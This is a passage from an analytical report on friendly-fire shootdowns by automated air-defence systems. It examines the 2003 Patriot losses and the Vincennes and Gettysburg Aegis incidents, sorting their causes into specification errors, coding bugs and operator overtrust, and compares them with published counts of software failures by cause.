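Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, which suggests conditions near the bottom of the table. However, many of these tracks did not come from aircraft, and CBS News found that the computers usually corrected such mistakes on their own. Errors also clustered. If several radars pick up the same interference, their agreement is weak evidence that a missile is real, but Central Command found that such agreement had made the operators more confident.

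Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's operational testing, asked UPI why Patriot was targeting any aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off during the war. However, a ban on engaging aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the software had classified both as missiles.

### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Sources differ on the rate of fratricide, the military's word for killing one's own side, in the same events. Hawley's 18 percent is based on 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two with friendly aircraft and nine with Iraqi missiles. CBS News counted 12 engagements, three of them "with our own planes", which makes 25 percent. Its count includes an F-16 that Patriot tracked but did not shoot at. The Defense Science Board also counted three fratricide incidents, but said clearly that the aircraft did the firing in the third.

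Two in 11 is the right count of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, but it is a poor measure of how error-prone the system was because it depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 200 Iraqi missiles and still shot down two jets, the rate would have been about 1 percent. For a pilot, the relevant figure is two losses in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000.

### Coding the losses

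CBS News reported that Army commanders at first said a computer "glitch" might have caused the Tornado's loss, but the published findings of the British and American investigations mention no bug. The jet's flight met the programmed criteria, and the software classified it accordingly. The criteria were wrong for a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so the immediate cause was a specification error. The transponder fault was a hardware failure, which is outside the three categories in this report. The cockpit warning did not cover some power failures, which was a second, contributory specification error. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended extending the warning to every kind of failure.

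Operator overtrust is harder to judge. The crew had the authority to hold fire and perhaps a minute to think, but they had no IFF reply, no Mode 1 codes and no outside picture of the airspace. On the published evidence, they lacked the information to reject the classification, so the overtrust code does not apply. It would apply if the console had clearly shown an object flying like an aircraft and the crew had time to look, but the British summary does not cover this.

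The F/A-18 shootdown needs separate classification codes for the false track and the shot. The false track was an implementation defect if Patriot was required to reject stray pulses from neighbouring radars, and a specification error if nobody had written that requirement. The requirements are not public, so the false track has to be coded "undecided".

On Hawley's account, the shot itself was a specification error. The launcher fired as designed, because it was ready and the system was in automatic mode. The fault was in the controls, which made an order to prepare the weapon also fire it. The tactical director did not know that he was approving a launch, so his order was not a case of overtrust. If Central Command is right that the command post deliberately ordered a launch, overtrust is possible, provided that somebody had time to check the target's speed.

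The Army board that recommended a reprimand thought the evidence available at the time was good enough for someone to abort the interceptors in flight, which would make the failure to do so a case of overtrust. Hawley calls that hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley's view is more convincing because there were only seconds between launch and impact.

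### The case against the crews' training

Hawley nevertheless makes a strong case that Patriot crews trusted the machine too much and that the Army had taught them to. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked for the research because he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The researchers read the investigators' files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

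Investigators found that the Army had had plenty of warning. Operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the results had not reached the people who trained crews. CBS News lists friendly-fire errors in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, Patriot would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had encountered false tracks before the invasion, but that Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait were not told.

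The Army had made its crews less able to notice a mistake. After the 1991 war it reduced their experience and training, and it often put newcomers in key positions. Crews practised "rote drills" and learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. An Army board concluded that Patriot was too lethal to give to crews with such limited training. Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 working paper, and a senior technical specialist on the investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

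More sceptical crews seem to have done better with the same equipment. Besides the battery that held its fire on the second F/A-18, Riggs describes the one involved in White's death, whose screen showed 15 ballistic missiles the next day. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

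A 1995 simulation also suggests that waiting before firing would have helped. As UPI describes it, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 percent without letting more hostile aircraft through. That result applies to aircraft, however, and a crew who believe a missile is diving on them may not have 60 seconds.

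In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, but Hawley found that fratricides were still far too frequent. In its fiscal year 2013 report, DOT&E still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

### The case that design came first

The system had to misclassify an aircraft before a crew could wrongly trust the classification, and much of the evidence against the design is in Hawley's research. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-total automation made sense for Safeguard because almost nothing else was flying there and the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and ambiguous tracks. Early studies that Hawley worked on found automatic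 mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it. That changed after 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Scuds made the Army more confident in the system.

Commanders wanted a pause in which a person could check the target, but the inherited automatic mode gave them few ways to insert one, so they improvised by ordering launchers kept on standby. They would not have needed this workaround, which led to White's death, if the system had included a proper step for confirming targets.

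McCarthy, who used a method that looks for weak controls throughout an organisation, also gave more weight to the broad criteria than to the crew's conduct. He recommended matching the criteria to the threats expected in each region, and asked whether batteries should ever operate alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy ones. He worked largely from the official summaries, so his thesis offers a better reading of the known facts but no independent evidence.

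Raytheon, which builds Patriot, stressed causes outside the system. Its spokesman said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that two of the Defense Science Board's shortfalls, identification and awareness of the wider situation, went beyond Patriot. Coyle blamed the software. Postol also suspected the homing, because the interceptors had turned sharply to reach jets that were not where the supposed missiles should have been.

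The case for blaming design is stronger for the immediate causes. Tighter criteria for classifying missiles would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, whereas a more sceptical crew could have saved it only by waiting while an apparent missile approached. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director could have made the same decisions without killing anyone if there had been no false track, or if setting the system to "ready" had not caused it to fire. Hawley's own diagram of the accidents' causes starts with designers automating tasks without working out what they were leaving to the operators.

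Training matters more for errors that nobody has foreseen. Engineers can tighten the criteria that misidentified one Tornado, but they can't predict every way a radar may mistake an aircraft for something else. The only protection against unforeseen errors is a crew with the time, information and confidence to doubt what the screen shows. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission often takes too long when the target is a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that war.

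### What remains secret or was never recorded

The public record doesn't show why the F/A-18 produced, or coincided with, a missile track. It also doesn't show what the operators could see in the final seconds, which procedures they broke, or whether the command post's order was to prepare or to fire. Some of the answers may be in classified files. The Defense Science Board received an additional assessment of the F/A-18's loss in March 2004, but its published summary contains almost nothing about it.

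Some questions about the shootdowns may be unanswerable because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

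## Investigations of two Aegis shootdowns, 1988 and 2024

The US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's data recorders were working, so investigators could compare what the crew remembered with what the ship's computers had held at the same second. The computers had recorded a climbing aircraft, but the crew had told their captain that it was descending. This case challenges the claim that overtrust explains most accidents with automated weapons, because the crew failed to use correct data. In 2024 USS Gettysburg, another cruiser with the same combat system, shot down an American fighter, and this time some of the equipment was faulty.

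### What Aegis does

Aegis is the combat system that US Navy cruisers and destroyers use against aircraft and missiles. Its radar can follow many objects at once. Its computers give each object a track number, share the tracks with other ships over a data link and control the ship's missiles.

The crew works in a darkened room called the combat information centre. An operator who selects a track can read its course, speed, altitude, range and IFF replies on a small text display. Senior officers also have four large screens that show the tracks on a map.

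Aegis can label tracks using rules that the crew switches on. One rule on Vincennes marked certain unknown aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the Iranian airliner's speed. People still made the decision to fire, and on Vincennes the captain turned a key to allow the launch.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest account of the 1988 shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The airport also served military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner, an Airbus bound for Dubai, climbed along a civilian air corridor that led towards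 the ships.

About three minutes after take-off, the operator responsible for identification saw an IFF reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies but got no answer, probably because the pilot was talking to air traffic controllers.

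Meanwhile one of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on the air picture to the senior officers, began calling out that the aircraft was descending, though it had been climbing since take-off. Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit the Airbus 38 seconds later at 13,500 feet.

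| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Altitude given by the crew (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 7,000, in a radio warning |
| 20 | About 10,000 | 10,000, in a radio warning |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700, one operator's memory |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800, another operator's memory |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000, another operator's memory |

The radio warnings were recorded at the time, so they are good evidence that the crew could read the altitude correctly during a gunfight. The three other figures were recalled afterwards, and later events may have distorted them. Fogarty noticed that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet while falling into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. But the reports of a descent cannot all be false memories of the crash, because several people, including Rogers, testified that they had heard them before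 the launch.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Fogarty's findings do not support some authors' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. The computers had recorded a steady climb and a single IFF code in Mode 3, which civilian and military aircraft both use. These data were consistent with an airliner, but the software did not use them to identify the aircraft. An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

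Aegis held correct data pointing towards an airliner, but neither Rogers nor his main adviser on air defence looked at it. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own screen and relied on what his officers told him. The adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, according to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, but passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had used Aegis as his only source of information, he might not have fired.

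The frigate USS Sides, a less advanced ship nearby, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, saw it climbing, detected no fighter radar and decided that it was no threat. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the Navy, explains that Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. This is the closest anyone came to trusting Aegis too much, but Aegis did have the right picture. Carlson wrongly assumed that the people using it did too. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, specialists on Sides recognised the airliner's commercial code at almost the same moment that Vincennes fired.

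### Displays and track numbers

Several features of Aegis made the crew's mistakes easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. The consoles could, but only as a number, and Fogarty's list of what they displayed includes no rate of climb. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

The false F-14 report probably came from the IFF controls. To query an aircraft, the operator positions a range gate, which sets how far away the equipment listens for a reply. The gate did not follow a selected aircraft automatically. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed on the airfield while the airliner flew several miles towards the ship. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface.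 A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query, and its reply would have appeared on the display as if it came from the airliner.

A change of track number may also have confused the crew. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while Sides numbered it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

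Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but he established only that the data link never gave the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. Somebody could still have used the airliner's old number, 4474. Fogarty's timeline gives Cox some support, because it shows one operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when the jet was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots, but the ship's crew reported afterwards that it had been doing 445.

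But the coordinator who called out the descent remembered the change of number. Aegis also dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after that operator looked at it, which was probably before most of the calls. The recorders did not preserve what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles, so nobody can check what he looked up. The old number may explain the wrong speed and perhaps an early report of a descent, but it does not explain the calls that continued until the launch.

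### Stress, expectation and a simpler mistake

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who are convinced of something unconsciously bend new information to fit it. Once the coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he expected to see it descend. Crist agreed and added fatigue and combat stress as factors.

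This explains why the mistake made the aircraft look more dangerous rather than less. It is hard to test, though, since stress could explain almost any wrong report in a battle. The specialists also arrived after the hearings had ended.

Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation: the coordinator had called out only the range and others took it for the altitude, or he had confused the two numbers on his display. The figures fit this well. Between 15 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers. A listener who heard "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" could easily have understood a falling altitude. Mistaking miles for thousands of feet would also have given an apparent descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which Crist wrote was the rate the coordinator was reporting.

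Confusion of the two numbers therefore best explains how the false reports began. Expectation better explains why no one challenged them, since everyone thought an F-14 was attacking and a descent fit that belief. A large screen that showed "ascending" next to the track would probably have exposed the mistake, whatever its origin.

Correct altitude information might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude determined Rogers's decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at him and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Both men were inferring what Rogers was thinking, and Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many.

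### Coding the Vincennes

Fogarty's analysts found no fault in the software, so there is no evidence of a coding bug. The missing altitude on the large screens and the IFF gate that did not move with the aircraft were specification errors, because the design did not suit a crowded strait next to an airport. Both contributed to the shootdown. The crew had read the altitude correctly for most of the flight, so the display was awkward but readable.

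The immediate cause was the decision to fire on an aircraft that the crew had misidentified, partly because of a false spoken report. This was human error but not overtrust, because Aegis had the correct altitude and IFF code for the airliner. It was not algorithm aversion either, because nobody weighed the system's data and rejected it. The identification operator did accept a Mode 2 reply after seeing it once or twice, which is the best argument for overtrust. But the equipment had received a real reply from another aircraft, and the mistake was to attribute it to the airliner. A control that left its gate on the airfield made that mistake more likely, so specification error is the better classification.

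The Vincennes shootdown therefore counts against the claim that overtrust causes most of these accidents. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, whose computers had labelled friendly jets as missiles, the Vincennes crew would have done better to rely more on the Aegis system.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites an official who said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones.

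Gettysburg then fired one missile at each of two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier and had been mistaken for cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Navy published its investigation a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

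Two systems that should have identified the jets, Link 16 and IFF, had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data link American aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening and come back shortly after nine. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members described several intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted military mode, did not appear. IFF data also did not match the tracks that ships were sharing.

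The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and nobody had told the new operators about the IFF fault. They also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

Not knowing about the fault made the missing replies look like much stronger evidence of a missile than they were. Suppose a healthy IFF system displays the replies of 98 out of 100 friendly jets. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault reduces the number of displayed replies to 70, a missing reply is only about three times as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know how well the equipment is working to judge what a missing reply means.

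Other sources of information were also poor that night. Gettysburg had restricted its radar until shortly before the shots because its helicopter was landing, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan the attack on Yemen. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that he was surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to hunt drones, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. One officer on the group's staff complained that the ships had never had enough time together to find out what did not work.

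The strike group's lawyer, who was not aboard the ship, noticed the mistake at about the time of the launches, on seeing friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes them calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options.

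### The software problem across the fleet

When the Navy released the investigation, an officer told reporters that the service had found several faults in the Aegis software after more than 30 of its ships had fought in the region. The one involving IFF affected how Aegis worked with other systems and existed "across the board", not just on Gettysburg or other cruisers. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

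Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system that connected Gettysburg with other units, including problems with identification and sharing tracks. It is unclear when the Navy realised that other ships had the IFF problem too.

### Coding the Gettysburg

The IFF software fault was probably an implementation defect. Nobody would sensibly specify a display that keeps old replies on the screen or leaves out new ones, and the Navy is fixing the problem by changing the software. But it could be a specification error if two systems each met their own requirements and failed to work together because nobody had specified how they should exchange data. This classification is provisional because the requirements are not public and some of the IFF failures may have been in the hardware. In either case, the fault was a contributory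 cause.

The evidence for overtrust is stronger here than in any of the earlier cases. According to Breaking Defense, investigators said the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes their finding that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Hodges had the authority to hold fire, and The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. This was an error of omission, because the equipment failed to mark the jets as friendly and the crew treated the missing reply as meaningful.

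The case for overtrust is weaker for the people who had just come on watch, because an operator who has not been told that IFF is broken lacks an important piece of information. The overtrust code fits Hodges better, since investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the risk from both the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills. However, the published accounts do not say how long he had to decide, which also weakens the case. The best classification is probable overtrust as the immediate cause. Not passing on what others knew about the equipment was a management failure, as at Dhahran.

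The two cases also have opposite implications for training, because the Vincennes crew needed to check what people said against Aegis, while the Gettysburg crew needed to doubt Aegis. Telling crews to trust the system more, or less, would have helped in one case and made the other worse. Both crews would have benefited from a habit of comparing several sources before firing and an honest report of which equipment was working.

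### What investigators blamed and what changed

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the captain | Acted prudently | Wrong to fire |
| Main causes cited | Iran's conduct, little time, stress and expectation | The captain's decision, too little joint training, weak backup from the crew, poor cohesion in the group |
| Verdict on the equipment | Worked as designed | IFF and data link unreliable |
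| Changes to equipment | Recommended: altitude on the large screens, an IFF gate that follows the selected aircraft | More than $55 million spent on correcting Aegis |
| Changes to training and procedure | Recommended: practice among civilian traffic, research on stress. Central Command also promised to correct the "assumed enemy" order | 15 training initiatives |

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaks before the 1988 report came out, said that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. The published report found nobody culpable, and Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. But Fogarty recommended changes to the displays and the IFF controls, and Crowe asked for more work on how Aegis presents information to people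 making quick decisions. The need for these changes shows that the design was part of the problem, even if Aegis "functioned as designed".

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the 2024 shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention software. It also omits that the IFF fault existed across the fleet and that the Navy was spending millions to correct Aegis.

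The repairs suggest that the Navy considered the software a serious danger to other crews, and a summary of the causes should have included it. They do not prove that the software mattered more than the crew. The $55 million covers Aegis faults in general, which the Navy would have had good reason to fix even if Gettysburg had never fired. Training was also a large part of the response, as the 15 initiatives show.

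### What the Navy has redacted

The 152-page Gettysburg report is the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the Truman group's mishaps, according to Breaking Defense. Air Force Times reports that many of its conclusions are blacked out, including those about accountability. The Navy also removed the names of those responsible and any punishments they received. A senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

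Even the consequences for the captain are unclear. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, which could suggest punishment, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. The released report does not name him.

The public record of the Vincennes shootdown was also incomplete at first. The Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of the investigation report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Cox notes that this version did not mention that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The fuller version now available still has many names redacted, but it gives the recorded altitude, the IFF codes and even individual button presses, often to the second.

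Press accounts of the Gettysburg report do not establish whether the software or a person reclassified the jets from "unknown" to cruise missiles, what the consoles showed at that moment, or whether the call to stop shooting came before the second launch. If the call came before that launch and Hodges heard it, the second shot would be much harder to excuse than the first.

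## What comparisons across cases show about causes

Dhahran, Lohatla, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg do not share one cause. Specification errors probably played a part in four of the six, coding bugs in two and overtrust in one.

Six events cannot show how common each kind of failure is, especially since these six are well known partly because so much about them became public. To generalise, researchers have either compared a few accidents closely or counted many failures by cause.

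### Decisions made years before an accident

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces several military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has typically used a waterfall sequence, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

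Ding argues that such late feedback leads to accidents in three ways. First, confusing displays and controls remain when a system enters service. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. Second, designers fail to anticipate how crews will use a system. Ding explains Dhahran this way, since specialists did not expect batteries to run for so long. Third, tests sometimes reveal a danger too late to fix it cheaply. Testers had seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles before it shot down the Tornado.

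The Aegis consoles on the Vincennes did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and in the mid-1970s he pressed for the display to include this information. RCA sent its requirements document to the Navy, which, Jaffe said, responded with one meeting of a few hours. More than a decade after his request, the Vincennes crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Jaffe was recalling events from long before, but Fogarty's list of what the consoles displayed supports his account.

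Ding tested the theory by comparing the record with what each rival explanation predicts about who made the important decisions, when they made them and what set off the accident. Besides the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, Ding examined the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The McCain was not using a weapon, but its navigation system had similar problems. In backup mode, crew members at different stations could take over the steering, which confused them about who controlled what. Touch screens had replaced mechanical throttles, and operators regularly disabled the screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

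Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs through repeated trials with users. When a rapid increase in flights caused an outage, the team and the tool's users worked out fixes within 12 hours.

These cases make it hard to dismiss the accidents as careless mistakes by crews, but they do not show that the waterfall sequence makes accidents more likely. Ding compares three accidents after late feedback with one success after early feedback. The comparison includes no waterfall system with a good safety record and no fatal accident with software that users had helped to shape. Kessel Run's tool also scheduled transport aircraft for 17 days, whereas Patriot has to identify missiles in seconds. Ding acknowledges that the Kabul evidence covers only one mission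 and that mistakes there had different consequences.

Ding also cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made during concept development. That figure counts decisions, so it does not show that early decisions cause the same share of accidents.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Ding offers this theory as an alternative to two older ones. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. It holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. "Normal" here means that accidents are inherent in the design, even if they are rare. Complex systems have parts that interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and tight coupling means each event triggers the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Managing fast-moving problems requires central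 control, while managing puzzling ones requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise, and an organisation cannot fully provide both.

The false missile track before the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. If Postol's guess is right, the interaction of two properly working radars produced the track. Ding accepts that this interaction was hard to predict. The theory fits Dhahran and the Tornado shootdown much less well. Engineers understood the Dhahran fault and had already corrected the software, and tests had revealed the misclassification in the Tornado case.

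High reliability theory is based on organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Its researchers credit habits such as deferring to expertise, learning from failures and letting the people closest to a problem take charge. Ding objects mainly that this theory, like normal accident theory, covers only what armed forces do once software is in service and leaves out how they bought and developed it. Ding adds that many of the studies looked at operations outside combat, where safety competed with few other goals.

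Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much in 2003, because Patriot gave them so little time and information. That is probably right about the Tornado but too pessimistic about the F/A-18, since Riggs's sources described another battery whose officers checked the flight data and held their fire.

The McCain collision shows a different weakness in high reliability theory, which treats experienced operators' ability to bypass procedures as a strength. The ship's captain had become used to running the navigation system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. He did so partly because he did not understand some of the system's automated functions. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby was a similar workaround, and it also had a fatal result.

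The Gettysburg case offers some evidence for all three theories. Several identification systems failed on the same night, as normal accident theory would predict. The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, which a highly reliable organisation would have passed on. The software problem existed across the fleet, which suggests that development and testing had missed it. Ding recognises that such overlaps are common and argues that bad development often comes first, producing needlessly complex systems that even good crews struggle to manage. This argument is convincing for confusing displays, but much less so for a poor handover between watches, which better software development would not have prevented.

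### Counting failures by cause

Counts of causes cover many more failures than these comparisons, but in far less detail. The best-known is in *Out of control* (2003), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), it covers 34 control system failures, including cases of crushing, gas releases and a listing drilling rig. The primary cause was inadequate specification in 44 percent of the failures, changes after the equipment entered service in 20 percent, design and implementation in 15 percent, operation and maintenance in 15 percent, and installation and commissioning in 6 percent.

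Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied software errors on two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. A 2017 summary of Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) lists 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Engineers found all of them during integration and system testing. In 52 percent of the Voyager errors and 47 percent of the Galileo errors, the software did not meet its functional requirements. This sounds as if about half were coding bugs.

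But Lutz asked "why" three times about each error, and the answers differed. Suppose a program accepts an impossible sensor reading. The fault in the program is a missing check on its input. The human error behind it may be that the programmer did not realise the check was necessary, perhaps because nobody had written that requirement down. Lutz found that the most common human error was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type.

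Later writers cite Lutz for the finding that safety-related errors mostly come from requirements. This summary is fair, but it combines implementation defects, such as a programmer misreading a sound requirement, with specification errors, such as a missing requirement. The same ambiguity affects a review that NASA (2013) described, in which engineers traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of requirements, design or interfaces rather than to coding errors.

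The results also depend on when the errors are found. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* covers 189 critical problems on seven spacecraft after launch. Of these, 44 concerned onboard software. Engineers corrected only the code in 15 cases and the design logic in nine, and added a new requirement in 11. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that requirements problems were less prominent than in the earlier study because testing had already removed many of them. Most of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events, and the rest compensated for hardware problems.

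In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, compiled a broader list of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. She judged that 40 percent involved missing code, which includes missing requirements and situations that nobody had anticipated. Her paper gives the share of traditional programming errors as 16 percent in one place and 18 percent in another. The 18 percent figure matches her table, which marks ten of the 55 incidents as such errors.

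| Failures counted | Missing or inadequate requirements | Errors in code | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 control system failures | 44% | 15% (includes design) | 41% |
| 44 software problems on spacecraft after launch | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace | 40% (all missing code) | 18% | 44% |

The last row adds up to more than 100 percent because Prokop put one incident in both categories. Her "everything else" includes wrong data files and mistaken commands.

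Errors in code are a minority in all three rows, so they probably do not cause most failures of automated weapons. The figures do not support a much more precise conclusion. HSE's 44 percent is 15 incidents out of 34. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent, and HSE chose them as instructive examples rather than at random. HSE's analysis has not changed since 1995.

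The mix of causes is probably different for weapons than for factories and spacecraft. Engineers can reproduce much of what a spacecraft will encounter, but peacetime tests of weapons rarely resemble a war with an enemy who is trying to fool the system. More specification errors may therefore go undetected until a weapon is in use.

None of these counts measures overtrust either, and spacecraft controllers often have hours to consult one another, while Patriot crews may have seconds. The nearest equivalent to overtrust in these counts is confusion about what correct software will do. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski found such confusion in 27 of 326 problems during tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and in seven of the 189 critical problems in flight. In one case, the command "deploy" closed an instrument's cover. Like the order to bring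 Patriot launchers to "ready", the command had an effect its wording did not suggest, so the case is a specification error rather than overtrust.

### Leveson's objection to sorting by cause

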